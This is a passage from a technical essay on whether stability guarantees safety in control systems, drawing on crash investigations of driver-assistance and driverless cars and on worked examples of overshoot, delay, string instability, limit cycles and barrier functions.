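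On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X was driving south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot system engaged. It was approaching a gore, the triangle of pavement where an exit lane splits from the main road. White lines bound the triangle on both sides, and at its far end stood a concrete barrier behind a crash cushion. The NTSB reconstructed the last ten seconds from the car's own log:

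- About 5.9 seconds before impact, and 560 feet from the cushion, the lane-keeping system steered left towards the gore.
- By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was entirely inside it. The vehicle it had been following had continued in the proper lane, so the cruise control no longer detected anything ahead and began to accelerate from 62 miles per hour towards its set speed of 75.
- The car hit the cushion at 71 miles per hour. Neither the automatic brakes nor the driver intervened, and the driver died in hospital.

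According to NTSB details in GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the car was near the centre of the gore about 3.5 seconds before impact and was tracking the painted lines on both sides. If the software mistook the space between those lines for a lane, the cross-track error was then near zero.

The NTSB found that the car entered the gore because of limitations in the vision software, and that Tesla had not designed the collision-avoidance systems to detect a crash cushion. It also cited the driver's failure to respond as part of the probable cause, and attributed that failure to distraction; a game was active on the driver's phone.

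The tracking itself seems to have been sound. According to the log, the system had also steered left on two earlier commutes, on 27 February and 19 March, at what appears to be the same spot, and each time the driver steered back within two seconds. An error that recurs at one place on the road looks more like a misread lane than a mechanical fault. This is not proven, because the crash and the fire did so much damage that investigators could not test the steering. They also do not know exactly why the software steered into the gore. One of the lines that marked it had worn away over part of its length, but The Almanac reported that NTSB staff could not say for sure that faded paint was responsible, because the crash had destroyed the video.

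### Two Fords in their lanes, 2024

Two later crashes involved cars that appear to have stayed in the correct lane. In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio, Texas, and Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, and three people died. Both cars were in BlueCruise, a hands-free mode in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road. The San Antonio car was travelling at 75 miles per hour and the Philadelphia car at 72. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) records no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the system before either impact.

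Lane-keeping could not have prevented these crashes, because the obstacle was in the lane, so prevention fell to the systems that control speed. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 miles per hour. At long range the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that acts only on high-confidence detections. In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5.

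In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Ford said the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is consistent with the crashes, because a system can work as designed and still drive into a parked car. The NTSB attributed the crashes mainly to the drivers. One was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and the other was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone, and driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit. The NTSB also faulted the cars' inability to respond in San Antonio and criticised Ford for allowing such a speed in a work zone in Philadelphia.

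The evidence on tracking is better for Philadelphia than for San Antonio. Data from three recording modules in the Philadelphia car show no evasive steering, which the NTSB takes to confirm that the car stayed in its lane for the last five seconds. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved nothing about the crash, so the conclusion rests on tyre marks in the middle of the lane and on small changes in steering angle, which are consistent with a system keeping the car in its lane. Neither car's published data include a cross-track error.

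### A pole in the intended path, 2024

On 21 May 2024 a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix pulled over at low speed in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software on 672 vehicles and set out the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). A collision could occur if four conditions held at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
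- The perception software had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was within the car's "intended path", for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The third condition makes this the closest real counterpart to the pillar in the first worked example. If the pole is in the intended path, a car that follows that path perfectly will hit it. Waymo's remedy also suggests that path tracking was not the problem, because Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard road edges to the map but listed no change to the steering control. Waymo gave no figure for how closely the car followed its path that day, so the conclusion that the tracking was sound is an inference from the description of the defect and its remedy.

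### Cases from 2026

More recent filings describe similar failures in less detail. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of cars running Avride's automated driving system. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), some cars failed to slow for stopped vehicles ahead, and some struck stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The investigators had made only a preliminary review of the videos and did not address tracking. In August Avride filed a recall over sideways manoeuvres in which its cars did not leave enough room for a vehicle in the next lane (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, 2026).

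Waymo also filed two recalls that year involving roads that are normally fit to drive on. In April, an unoccupied car detected water on a flooded road it could not safely cross, slowed down, but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In April and May, other Waymo cars drove into motorway construction zones, some past ramp-closure signs and others between cones marking off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) mentions no collision in the construction zones. Waymo's software remedy was to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more weight against other motorway hazards, and slow cars that may already be inside one.

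## Overshoot and oscillation in systems that are stable

In the collision examples so far, the robot's error always shrank, because the front wheels in the model could turn to any angle instantly. In a more realistic model, the error can change sign, or grow before it decays. The robot can then cross a clear path and hit something on the far side, even though the closed loop is asymptotically stable.

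### Swinging past the path

Gupta and Srinivasa also give a plainer steering law, which adds a correction for the cross-track error to one for the heading:

φ = −(K_p e + K_d v sin ψ).

For small angles, with the error measured at the rear axle and a distance L between the axles, this law gives

d²e/dt² = −(v²/L)(K_p e + K_d de/dt).

A weight on a spring with friction obeys the same equation. If v²K_p/L is 1 per second squared and we write 2ζ for v²K_d/L, it becomes

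e″ + 2ζe′ + e = 0,

where each prime stands for one rate of change with time. The number ζ is the damping ratio. With ζ = 0 the robot weaves from side to side forever. With ζ of 1 or more, a robot that starts parallel to the path returns to it without crossing.

Let the robot start 2 metres to the left of the path and parallel to it, with a wall 0.8 metres to the right of the path. For ζ between 0 and 1, the first swing carries the robot past the path by

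2·exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) metres.

| Damping ratio ζ | Swing past the path | Wall at 0.8 m |
|--|--|--|
| 0.1 | 1.46 m | hits |
| 0.2 | 1.05 m | hits |
| 0.28 | 0.80 m | just misses |
| 0.5 | 0.33 m | misses |
| 1 | none | misses |

(The distances are how far the robot would swing if there were no wall.) With ζ = 0.2, the robot reaches the wall after about 2.5 seconds, still moving sideways at 0.76 metres per second.

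Every row of the table is asymptotically stable, and one Lyapunov function covers them all. Take V = e²/2 + (e′)²/2, the energy of the weight on the spring. It changes at the rate −2ζ(e′)², which is never positive, and LaSalle's argument deals with the moments when e′ is zero. In the ζ = 0.2 collision, V has already fallen by 70 per cent when the robot touches the wall. (The same V also marks out a region of starting states from which no motion reaches the wall, though a cautious one.)

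More damping often cures overshoot, but there is a practical limit to how much can be added, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh. In theory, some K_d gives critical damping (ζ = 1) for any K_p. In practice, the velocity signal is noisy and delayed, so K_d cannot be too large, and therefore K_p cannot be either. Quadrupling the pull towards the path (K_p) without changing the friction term (K_d) halves ζ. If ζ starts at 0.28, this turns a near miss into a swing of 1.28 metres.

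### Growth before decay

An error can also grow at first without any oscillation. Consider

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

Engineers usually test the stability of a linear system by computing the eigenvalues of its coefficient matrix. These give the long-run rates of growth or decay. For the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), both eigenvalues are −1, so the system is asymptotically stable. But a motion that starts at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 follows x₁ = 10t·exp(−t), which rises to 3.7 after one second before it decays.

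Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and can correct its sideways position directly. Let x₁ be its sideways error in metres and x₂ its heading error in radians. If it starts on its path with a heading error of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, it drifts 37 centimetres off the path in the first second. It could therefore hit a wall 30 centimetres from the path, even though its heading error shrinks from the start.

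The squared distance x₁² + x₂² rises at first, so it can't serve as a Lyapunov function. The function x₁² + 100x₂² falls along every motion, but for the motion from x₂ = 1, it guarantees only that x₁ stays below 10. This bound is nearly three times the actual peak.

To limit such growth, *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019) uses feedback to reduce a lower bound, computed from the matrix, on the worst-case growth. For the matrix above, this bound is about 2.6. The method can also count only the machine's states and leave out the controller's internal variables, which is sensible because those variables can't collide with anything.

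A growth factor depends on the units, though. If we measure x₁ in tens of metres, the coefficient 10 becomes 1 and the distance from equilibrium never grows, but the vehicle still hits the wall. To judge safety, the designer needs to know the peak in metres and the position of the wall.

Making a system converge faster can make the period before it settles more dangerous. *Transients in quasi-controllable systems. Overshooting, stability and instability* (2009) warns that overshoot grows when a designer chooses the feedback for the greatest possible degree of stability. Sussmann and Kokotovic (1989), in *Peaking and stabilization*, call this the peaking phenomenon. Feedback can make a controllable linear system decay as fast as the designer likes, but in general its motions "go far away before they go to zero".

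In a small example, let e follow e″ + 2ke′ + k²e = 0, starting from rest at e = 1. It never crosses zero, and a larger k brings it back sooner. But its speed peaks at 0.37k, so k = 10 gives a peak ten times as high as k = 1. Now let the rate of change w = de/dt feed into a second system,

dx/dt = −(1 + w)x³/2.

When w = 0, x decays to zero from every starting value, but when w is below −1, x grows. For k = 1, w never drops below −0.37, so x shrinks throughout. For k = 10, w dips to −3.7, and if x starts at 2, it goes to infinity after 0.13 seconds, before e has halved.

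Sussmann and Kokotovic (1991), in *The peaking phenomenon and the global stabilization of nonlinear systems*, analyse cascades in which a linear system drives a nonlinear one that is stable by itself. They show that peaking does less damage if the nonlinear terms grow slowly enough. Lowering the gain is not a general remedy. Sepulchre, in *Slow peaking and low-gain designs for global stabilization of nonlinear systems*, describes a slow form of peaking that limits how large a region of attraction weak controls can achieve.

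### Steering by an old measurement

Cameras and computers take time, so a robot often steers by where it was a moment ago. Suppose its heading measurement is current but its position arrives τ seconds late. Near the path, the follower's equation becomes

de/dt = −k·e(t − τ).

With the delay, a motion that decays without oscillating has the form exp(−st), and substituting this gives k = s·exp(−sτ). The right-hand side is at most 1/(eτ), or about 0.37/τ, so no such motion exists once kτ exceeds about 0.37, and the robot oscillates about the path. The oscillation still dies away until kτ reaches π/2, or about 1.57. At that value the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late and sustains a steady oscillation, and above it the oscillation grows.

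For k = 2 per second, the error oscillates once the delay exceeds 0.18 seconds, and the loop becomes unstable at 0.79 seconds. Between those limits, the stability test is little help in predicting how far the robot swings. If the robot has been standing 2 metres off its path when the controller starts, it goes about 8 centimetres past the path with a delay of 0.25 seconds, 1 metre past with 0.5 seconds, and 2 metres past with 0.75 seconds. In the last case the overshoot is as large as the initial error, although the equilibrium is still asymptotically stable.

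Many path trackers have no explicit gain k and instead aim at a point on the path some distance ahead, called the lookahead distance. Stanley's law can be read the same way, since it points the front wheels at the point on the path v/k metres ahead. If ℓ is the lookahead distance, then k = v/ℓ, and kτ = vτ/ℓ is the distance the robot covers during the delay divided by the lookahead distance. To avoid oscillation, the lookahead distance must be at least 2.7 times the distance covered during the delay.

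This is how a tracker that works well at low speed can start to weave at higher speed. With ℓ fixed at 1 metre and a delay of 0.2 seconds, kτ is 0.2 at 1 metre per second, 0.8 at 4 and 1.6 at 8, where the tracker is unstable. Stanley's law avoids this problem by keeping k fixed, so its lookahead distance grows with speed. But a long lookahead makes a robot cut corners, which is also a hazard.

Delay can also invalidate a safety proof. The barrier rule for a robot approaching a wall limited its speed to γ times the distance d. A robot that always drives at that limit, but measures d with a delay τ, follows dd/dt = −γ·d(t − τ), the same equation as before. Here, crossing zero means hitting the wall. For γ = 5 per second, the equilibrium at the wall is stable for delays up to 0.31 seconds, but the robot avoids hitting the wall only for delays up to 0.07 seconds.

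Orosz and Ames, in *Safety Functionals for Time Delay Systems*, give the same warning in general terms and extend barrier functions to systems with delays. With a delay, the current position and speed no longer determine what happens next, so the state has to include the whole recent history of the motion, and the barrier is a function of that history. In their example, they found the barrier condition hard to check over the entire set, and their simulations suggest that it can hold only for short delays.

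### Disturbances that grow along a line of cars

A group of vehicles can be unstable even when each vehicle in it is stable. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) adjusts a car's speed to keep a set time gap to the car in front. An ACC car has local stability, also called plant stability, if it settles at the right distance behind a leader driving at constant speed. String stability also requires disturbances to shrink as they pass from car to car.

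If each car enlarges a dip in speed by 10 per cent, the twentieth follower slows about 6.7 times (1.1²⁰) as much as the leader did. Cars amplify a dip because they respond late. By the time a follower slows down, its gap is already too short, so it has to drop below the speed of the car ahead to open the gap again, and the next car has to respond to a deeper dip.

Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, compare stability conditions for a simple car-following model with desired time gap T and response time τ. Each car is locally stable for any positive T and τ. The line is string stable only if T is at least 2τ. If T is at least 4τ, the line meets the strictest condition, overdamped string stability, and disturbances also die out without oscillating. According to the paper, this guarantees that the cars avoid collisions while following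 one another.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, put the question to seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. In more than 1,200 miles of driving, each car followed a leader through set patterns of speed changes. They then fitted a model in which the acceleration is

k₁(s − η − t_h v) + k₂Δv,

where s is the gap, η the gap at standstill, t_h the desired time gap, v the car's own speed and Δv the leader's speed minus its own. The model also includes a sensing delay. All seven cars were string unstable, at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

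If we ignore the delay, Korbmacher and colleagues' condition for string stability becomes k₁t_h² + 2k₂t_h ≥ 2. For one sedan at its closest setting, the fitted values were k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and t_h = 0.82 seconds, so the left-hand side is about 0.59, well short of the required 2. With the same gains, the car would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition, and accounting for the delay would raise that further.

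To check the result on the road, Gunter and colleagues lined up seven identical sedans of this model behind a computer-driven car at 50 miles per hour. The leader slowed to 44. Each follower braked harder than the one before, and the last fell below 25 miles per hour, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, so control went back to the driver. A 6-mile-per-hour dip had become one of 25, a growth of roughly 23 per cent per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 miles per hour, so it understated the problem. (Korbmacher and colleagues give the final dip as 19 miles per hour, which is the increase and not the total.)

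None of these cars crashed. Gunter and colleagues also caution that a collision in their simulations might not happen on the road, because real cars also have emergency braking. The danger is that cars at the back have to brake hard for a minor event far ahead. In a road test that Korbmacher and colleagues review, seven cars with ACC and lane-centring drove almost 500 kilometres, and platoons of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk collisions.

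Other track tests showed the same instability. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) saw it even when slight changes in road slope were the only disturbance. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, tested ten cars of different makes at 30 to 60 kilometres per hour. They confirmed the instability and warned of new safety risks as more cars use ACC.

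Electric cars may do better, because their motors respond faster. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, reanalysed existing test data and found that electric cars under ACC varied their speed less than combustion cars and had over 85 per cent fewer critical safety events. The data covered 269 electric followers and only 57 combustion ones, but the finding suggests that the 2018 results may not hold for every car now on sale.

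It is less clear whether human drivers are more stable. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, report that a line of 25 human-driven cars damped disturbances, while a simulated ACC line amplified them into stop-and-go waves. They simulated the ACC line, using parameters from Gunter's team, because nobody has measured one that long in ordinary traffic. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which 22 human drivers on a circular track went from smooth flow to a traffic jam.

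Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) found that an ACC whose radar monitors two vehicles ahead can be string stable in a wide range of conditions without communication between cars. An adopted amendment to the UN rules on driver assistance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), includes provisions to maintain string stability.

Even then, it matters which kind of string stability a designer proves. A common version, called L₂, limits a disturbance's total energy over time but not its peak. *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025) reports a simulated line of five cars that was string stable in the L₂ sense but still showed small overshoots, which may have come from the lack of a limit on the peak or from noise. A collision depends on the smallest gap, so proving L₂ string stability doesn't rule one out. Chen, Orosz and Molnar (2024),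 in *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles*, derive both stable and safe choices of gain for a car that responds with a lag.

### Swings that never die out

In November 2023, a driver testing an assisted car on German motorways noticed that it never settled behind a leader driving at constant speed. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) recorded 40 stretches of this behaviour in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*. The car's speed rose and fell by about 0.92 metres per second around its average, with a period of 27 seconds, so the gap to the leader varied by about 4 metres either side of its average.

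This car is not asymptotically stable, unlike the damped robot, whose oscillation decays. Its motion looks like a limit cycle, a repeating swing whose size the system determines, because the swing was nearly the same size in all 40 stretches. A frictionless ball in a bowl also swings forever, but the size of its swing depends on where it was released. Donà and colleagues do not identify the cause of the car's oscillation.

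The simplest way to produce a limit cycle is to use a controller that can only steer hard left or hard right. Gupta and Srinivasa point out that the error does not stay at zero under such a controller. Suppose it moves the robot sideways at 0.5 metres per second, always towards the path, but reacts 0.4 seconds late. The robot overshoots by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 metres on each side and repeats the cycle every 1.6 seconds, wherever it started. It would hit a wall 10 centimetres from the path but not one 30 centimetres away. Interactions between parts of the software can also keep a vehicle from settling, as when Caltech's driverless car Alice stuttered at the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge.

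Some limit cycles repel nearby motions. When Orosz and Ames use a delayed value of x in the first term of Tedrake's example, dx/dt = −x + x³, the equilibrium at zero stays stable for delays below π/2, but for delays above 1.162 an unstable limit cycle surrounds it. Oscillations inside the cycle die out and larger ones grow, so a test with a small disturbance would give the wrong impression of how the system handles a large one.

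The delay can also come from a human. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections arrive too late or are too strong, and each one adds to the next swing. Because the pilot is part of the closed loop, the loop can oscillate even if the aircraft would settle with the controls held still. An alarmed pilot may correct harder, which raises k in the simple delay equation and makes the oscillation worse.

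On 10 May 1967, the NASA pilot Bruce Peterson was gliding the M2-F2, an experimental wingless aircraft, towards a dry lakebed in California. According to NASA, the aircraft began rolling from side to side in a pilot-induced oscillation. Peterson recovered, but then saw a rescue helicopter that seemed to be in the way, and drifted to a part of the lakebed without the markings that helped pilots judge their height. The aircraft hit the ground before its landing gear was fully down and rolled over six times. Peterson survived but later lost sight in one eye to an infection.

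The oscillation ended before the crash, so it is hard to say how much it contributed. NASA did treat the aircraft's control problems as real, and added a third fin to address them when it rebuilt the M2-F2. If the only test had been whether the rolling died out, the last flight would have passed until a few seconds before impact.

### Oscillating on purpose

A walking robot needs an oscillation that never dies out. At each step, the body tips forward over one foot and the other foot catches it. If this motion decayed to an equilibrium, the robot would stand still. Designers therefore look for a limit cycle that attracts nearby motions, so that the effect of a small stumble shrinks from step to step. Safety depends on whether the cycle and the motions that return to it stay in the safe set. A gait whose side-to-side sway fits one corridor may scrape the walls of a narrower one.

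If the hazard is a fall, a simple model shows where one part of the safe set ends. The model treats the body as a weight that stays 1 metre above the ground, on a leg of negligible mass. Gravity accelerates the body away from the foot in proportion to its horizontal distance x from the foot, so that x″ = ω²x, with ω about 3.1 per second. The body comes to rest above the foot only if the foot lands v/ω ahead of it, where v is the body's forward speed. At 1 metre per second, that distance is 32 centimetres. If the robot can place its foot at most 50 centimetres ahead, it can stop in a single step from any speed up to about 1.6 metres per second. If a shove raises its speed to 2 metres per second, the foot would have to land 64 centimetres ahead, which is out of reach, so the robot has to take more steps to avoid falling.

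## Whether stability is necessary for safety

A robot that converges to its path can still hit something on the way or swing past the path into a wall. Many engineers accept this but still consider stability necessary for safety. In practice, a safety-critical controller often needs a guarantee of stability to obtain certification, as Alegre, Feron and Pande (2009) note in *Using Ellipsoidal Domains to Analyze Control Systems Software*.

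According to the argument that stability is necessary for safety, an unstable system will reach a hazard if it runs for long enough. Disturbances always occur because floors are uneven and sensors are noisy, and an unstable system magnifies even the smallest ones.

### Robots that have to balance

The argument that stability is necessary for safety works best for robots that have to balance. El Mabsout gives the example of a robot like a Segway, the two-wheeled scooter on which a rider stands. If its controller is unstable, its deviation from upright grows and the rider may fall. El Mabsout concludes only that stability is often a safety criterion, not that it always is.

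In the simple model of a walking robot's body, x″ = ω²x with ω about 3.1 per second, a small error grows quickly. If the body starts at rest 1 millimetre off centre, it is about 1.1 centimetres off after one second and about 25 centimetres off after two.

To stay up without stepping, the robot has to shift the point where the floor pushes back on its foot. Let p be the position of that point, with both p and x measured from the middle of the foot. The equation becomes

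x″ = ω²(x − p),

and the combination ξ = x + x′/ω changes at the rate ω(ξ − p). A controller that keeps p further out than ξ, say p = 1.5ξ, makes ξ shrink, and x follows it to zero. But p can't leave the foot. If the foot extends 10 centimetres each way, no ankle movement can reduce ξ once it exceeds 10 centimetres, and the robot has to take a step or fall. A push that gives the upright body a speed of a little over 0.3 metres per second is enough.

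The closed loop of a standing humanoid robot has to be stable, because the body is unstable on its own and falls as soon as the controller stops working. Most machines have an emergency stop because they are safest with the power off, but cutting the power to a standing humanoid makes it fall over.

ISO, the international standards organisation, is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". It defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. Such a standard would fill a gap because, according to IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or statically stable.

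The standard is not finished. *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that it was still a working draft in June 2025. ISO now lists it as a committee draft under review. DIN, the German institute, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that there was no publication date, although the European Union's new machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

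In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled the Digit 5, a humanoid built to work near people without the barriers that earlier models needed. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting presumably also means it doesn't have to balance. The same article describes legged humanoids as less predictable than similar machines on wheels, and a bigger safety risk near people.

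### A proof for linear systems

For linear systems, a version of the claim is a theorem. Suppose the closed loop is dx/dt = Ax, where x lists the state variables and A is a fixed matrix. Suppose also that some bounded set around the equilibrium x = 0 is forward invariant. The set fits inside a ball of some radius R and contains a smaller ball of radius r, both centred on the equilibrium.

Take any starting state x(0) other than zero, and shrink or stretch it to length r. The rescaled state lies in the set, so its motion never gets further than R from the equilibrium. In a linear system, multiplying the starting state by a number multiplies the whole motion by that number. The original motion therefore satisfies

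|x(t)| ≤ (R/r)·|x(0)|

at all later times. For any tolerance ε, the choice δ = εr/R meets the definition of stability.

In Maghenem and Sanfelice's example, the invariant ellipse contains the disc of radius 1 and fits inside the disc of radius √10, so no motion gets farther from the equilibrium than about 3.2 times its starting distance. But the motions never converge to the equilibrium, so the theorem gives stability but not asymptotic stability.

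Alegre and colleagues use a related result for control software, which computes a new state at each tick of a clock. They write that such a linear system converges to zero if and only if it has an invariant ellipsoid. This is slightly wrong, because a system that never changes its state keeps every ellipsoid invariant and does not converge. To converge, the system must map some ellipsoid strictly inside itself at each step.

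The theorem implies that, for every bounded region around an unstable linear loop's equilibrium, the loop will leave the region from at least one starting state inside it. A humanoid robot that has lost power is unstable in this way, and since it can fall in any direction, leaving the region means hitting the floor.

The set must both be bounded and contain a ball. Suppose a robot's error obeys dx/dt = x and the only wall is on one side, at x = −1. A robot that starts at a positive x moves away from the wall at increasing speed. It is safe because the region x ≥ 0 is forward invariant, but that region is unbounded and the equilibrium is unstable. The single point x = 0 is also forward invariant, and it is bounded, but it contains no ball. A robot that starts exactly there stays there unless it is disturbed, and even the smallest push makes it move away.

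### Unstable systems that stay safe

Real robots are not linear, and an error that grows near the equilibrium may stop growing further out. A standard example is

dx/dt = x(1 − x²).

Near zero, x² is negligible and the equation dx/dt = x(1 − x²) is close to dx/dt = x, so zero is unstable. A motion that starts at 0.01 passes 0.9 after 5.3 seconds but never reaches 1, where the rate of change is zero. The rate is −6 at x = 2 and +6 at x = −2, so by Nagumo's condition no motion that starts in the interval [−2, 2] leaves it.

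If x is a robot's position in metres across a corridor 4 metres wide, the robot can't stay on the centre line, but it never touches a wall. Even a steady sideways push of 5 metres per second would not move it far enough to touch one.

The points 1 and −1 are stable, so the designer could choose one of them instead, but other systems have no stable equilibrium. Suppose that a robot circles a marked point at a constant rate while its distance from the point follows the same equation. Every motion that starts away from the point approaches a limit cycle of radius 1, and the robot never comes to rest. The Lorenz system, a 1963 model of convection that became the best-known example of chaos, doesn't even have a stable cycle at its usual settings, yet its motions stay in a bounded region.

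A robot parked in a clear spot is safe, but it does not converge to its goal or to any path. It is still stable in the strict sense, because if someone moves it by a centimetre, it stays a centimetre from where it was. So the parked robot shows only that safety does not require asymptotic stability. Its safety also depends on its brakes. In the model dx/dt = 0, nothing resists a disturbance, so a creep of 1 millimetre per second would carry the robot into a wall 1 metre away in about 17 minutes.

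### Cars that leave their stable range

A car may have to leave its normal stable range to avoid a collision. Two quantities show how close the car is to spinning. The sideslip angle is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, and the yaw rate is how fast it rotates about its vertical axis.

Brown, Funke and colleagues, in *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles*, gave a test car at Stanford University two sets of limits. The stability envelope limits sideslip and yaw rate, and from every state inside it, some steering command keeps the car inside. The environmental envelope contains the positions that are on the road and clear of obstacles. For their car at 10 metres per second on dry asphalt, their formulas give a yaw-rate limit of about 42 degrees per second and, when the car is not rotating, a sideslip limit of about 10 degrees.

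Every hundredth of a second, the controller replanned the next four seconds of driving. It followed a given path, departing from it only when necessary. In one test, the path through a hairpin was too tight for the car's speed, and the car swung wide instead of spinning. In another, an obstacle blocked the path in the middle of a bend.

Both envelopes are soft limits, which a plan can exceed for a penalty. The optimisation adds a penalty of 30,000 for each metre over the obstacle limit and 5 for each radian per second over the yaw-rate limit. Coming 1 centimetre too close to an obstacle therefore adds 300, whereas exceeding the yaw-rate limit by 0.1 radians per second adds 0.5. If the car can't respect both limits, the controller will normally violate the stability limit first.

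The published tests do not show this. The car reached its yaw-rate limit while avoiding the obstacle, and the controller still enforced that limit. Brown and colleagues note that this can take the car further from the path than it needs to go to avoid contact. Leaving the stability envelope does not necessarily mean losing control, because in their tests the car could go outside it briefly and return.

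Studies of drifting provide stronger evidence. A drifting car slides at a large sideslip angle, with its driven tyres past their grip limit. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, explain that a steady drift is a saddle point, an equilibrium that the car approaches from a few directions and moves away from in most others. The driver therefore has to keep adjusting the steering and throttle to hold the drift.

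They review two earlier studies that used drifting to avoid a crash. In one, a real car made a drifting U-turn to avoid a head-on collision with an obstacle, in conditions where automatic emergency braking and steering fail. Planning the manoeuvre took so much computation that the researchers had to do it in advance. In the other, a controller that used drifting to avoid a collision at a T-junction outperformed anti-lock braking and a more conventional steering controller.

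A drifting car, like a standing humanoid, is unstable without control, but a controller that holds the drift makes the closed loop stable around it. These studies therefore show that always keeping a car in its ordinary stable range can be a mistake, but they do not quite show an unstable closed loop keeping a car safe.

Production stability-control systems brake individual wheels to keep the car in that range and prevent a skid, but Ilie and colleagues point out that they are poorly suited to ending one. The team trained a controller by trial and error, first to race and then to recover from skids, and compared it with Stanley's steering law. In simulations from 294 out-of-control starting states, the trained controller recovered nearly three times as often as Stanley's law. In tests of a one-tenth-scale car from one starting state, it recovered half the time, while Stanley's law never did.

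A car can regain stability and still collide. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, observe that a skidding car that returns to its lane may hit a vehicle there. They trained a controller to stop the skid and steer round obstacles at the same time, and tested it in simulation, including runs with physical steering hardware.

### Stability of a region

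In the corridor example, the centre line is unstable, but the interval [−2, 2] attracts states outside it. At x = 3, the state moves back toward the interval at a rate of 24. Control theorists call this set stability. Stability and asymptotic stability of a set S are defined as they are for an equilibrium, but with the distance to S instead of the distance to a point.

Every state inside S is at distance zero from S, so the definition allows the system to oscillate, circle or wander there, but not to leave. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) note in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that an asymptotically stable set must be forward invariant.

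A set that no motion leaves need not be stable. In Tedrake's example dx/dt = −x + x³, no motion leaves the interval [−1, 1], because its end points are equilibria, but motions that start just outside it move away. If the unsafe states are those outside the interval, the system is formally safe, yet a small outward push at either end point is enough to make it leave and not return.

The barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) excludes such cases if it also holds outside the set, where it forces h to rise. For dx/dt = −x + x³ with h = 1 − x², the rate is

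dh/dt = 2x²h.

Inside the interval this is never negative, so the condition holds. Outside, it is negative and the condition fails.

Ames and colleagues prove the general result. If h is a control barrier function on a region that extends beyond the safe set, and its gradient is nonzero everywhere on the set's boundary, then any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the barrier condition makes the safe set asymptotically stable as well as forward invariant. The function that is zero inside the set and −h outside it acts as a Lyapunov function. Ames and colleagues stress that this helps in practice, because the controller drives the system back if noise or model error pushes it out of the safe set.

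The robot that must keep v ≤ d per second has to back out if someone shoves it into its safety margin. At 10 centimetres past d = 0, the rule requires v ≤ −0.1 metres per second.

A lasting disturbance enlarges the stable region. Suppose the robot drives at the limit but its wheels always carry it towards the wall 0.1 metres per second faster than commanded. It moves up to 10 centimetres into the margin. Nanayakkara and colleagues add a term to the barrier condition to guard against such errors. In this example, their method amounts to a stricter limit such as v ≤ d − 0.1. With that limit, errors of up to 0.1 metres per second leave the original safe set asymptotically stable, and an error of 0.15 metres per second enlarges the stable region by 5 centimetres.

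### From robust safety to set stability

Ames and colleagues start from a barrier function that holds beyond the safe set. Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, starts from safety alone and shows that set stability follows if the safety survives disturbances. Liu adds a disturbance w to the closed loop,

dx/dt = f(x) + w(t),

where w may vary in any way as long as its size never exceeds a bound D. The system is robustly safe if no such disturbance can take it from a permitted starting state into the unsafe set. Let Ω be the set of all states that the system can reach from the permitted starting states, together with the edge of that set. Mathematicians call Ω the closure of the reachable set.

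Liu makes three assumptions besides robust safety:

- In any bounded region, the values of f at two states differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them.
- Ω touches neither the unsafe set nor its edge.
- Either Ω is bounded or a single L works everywhere.

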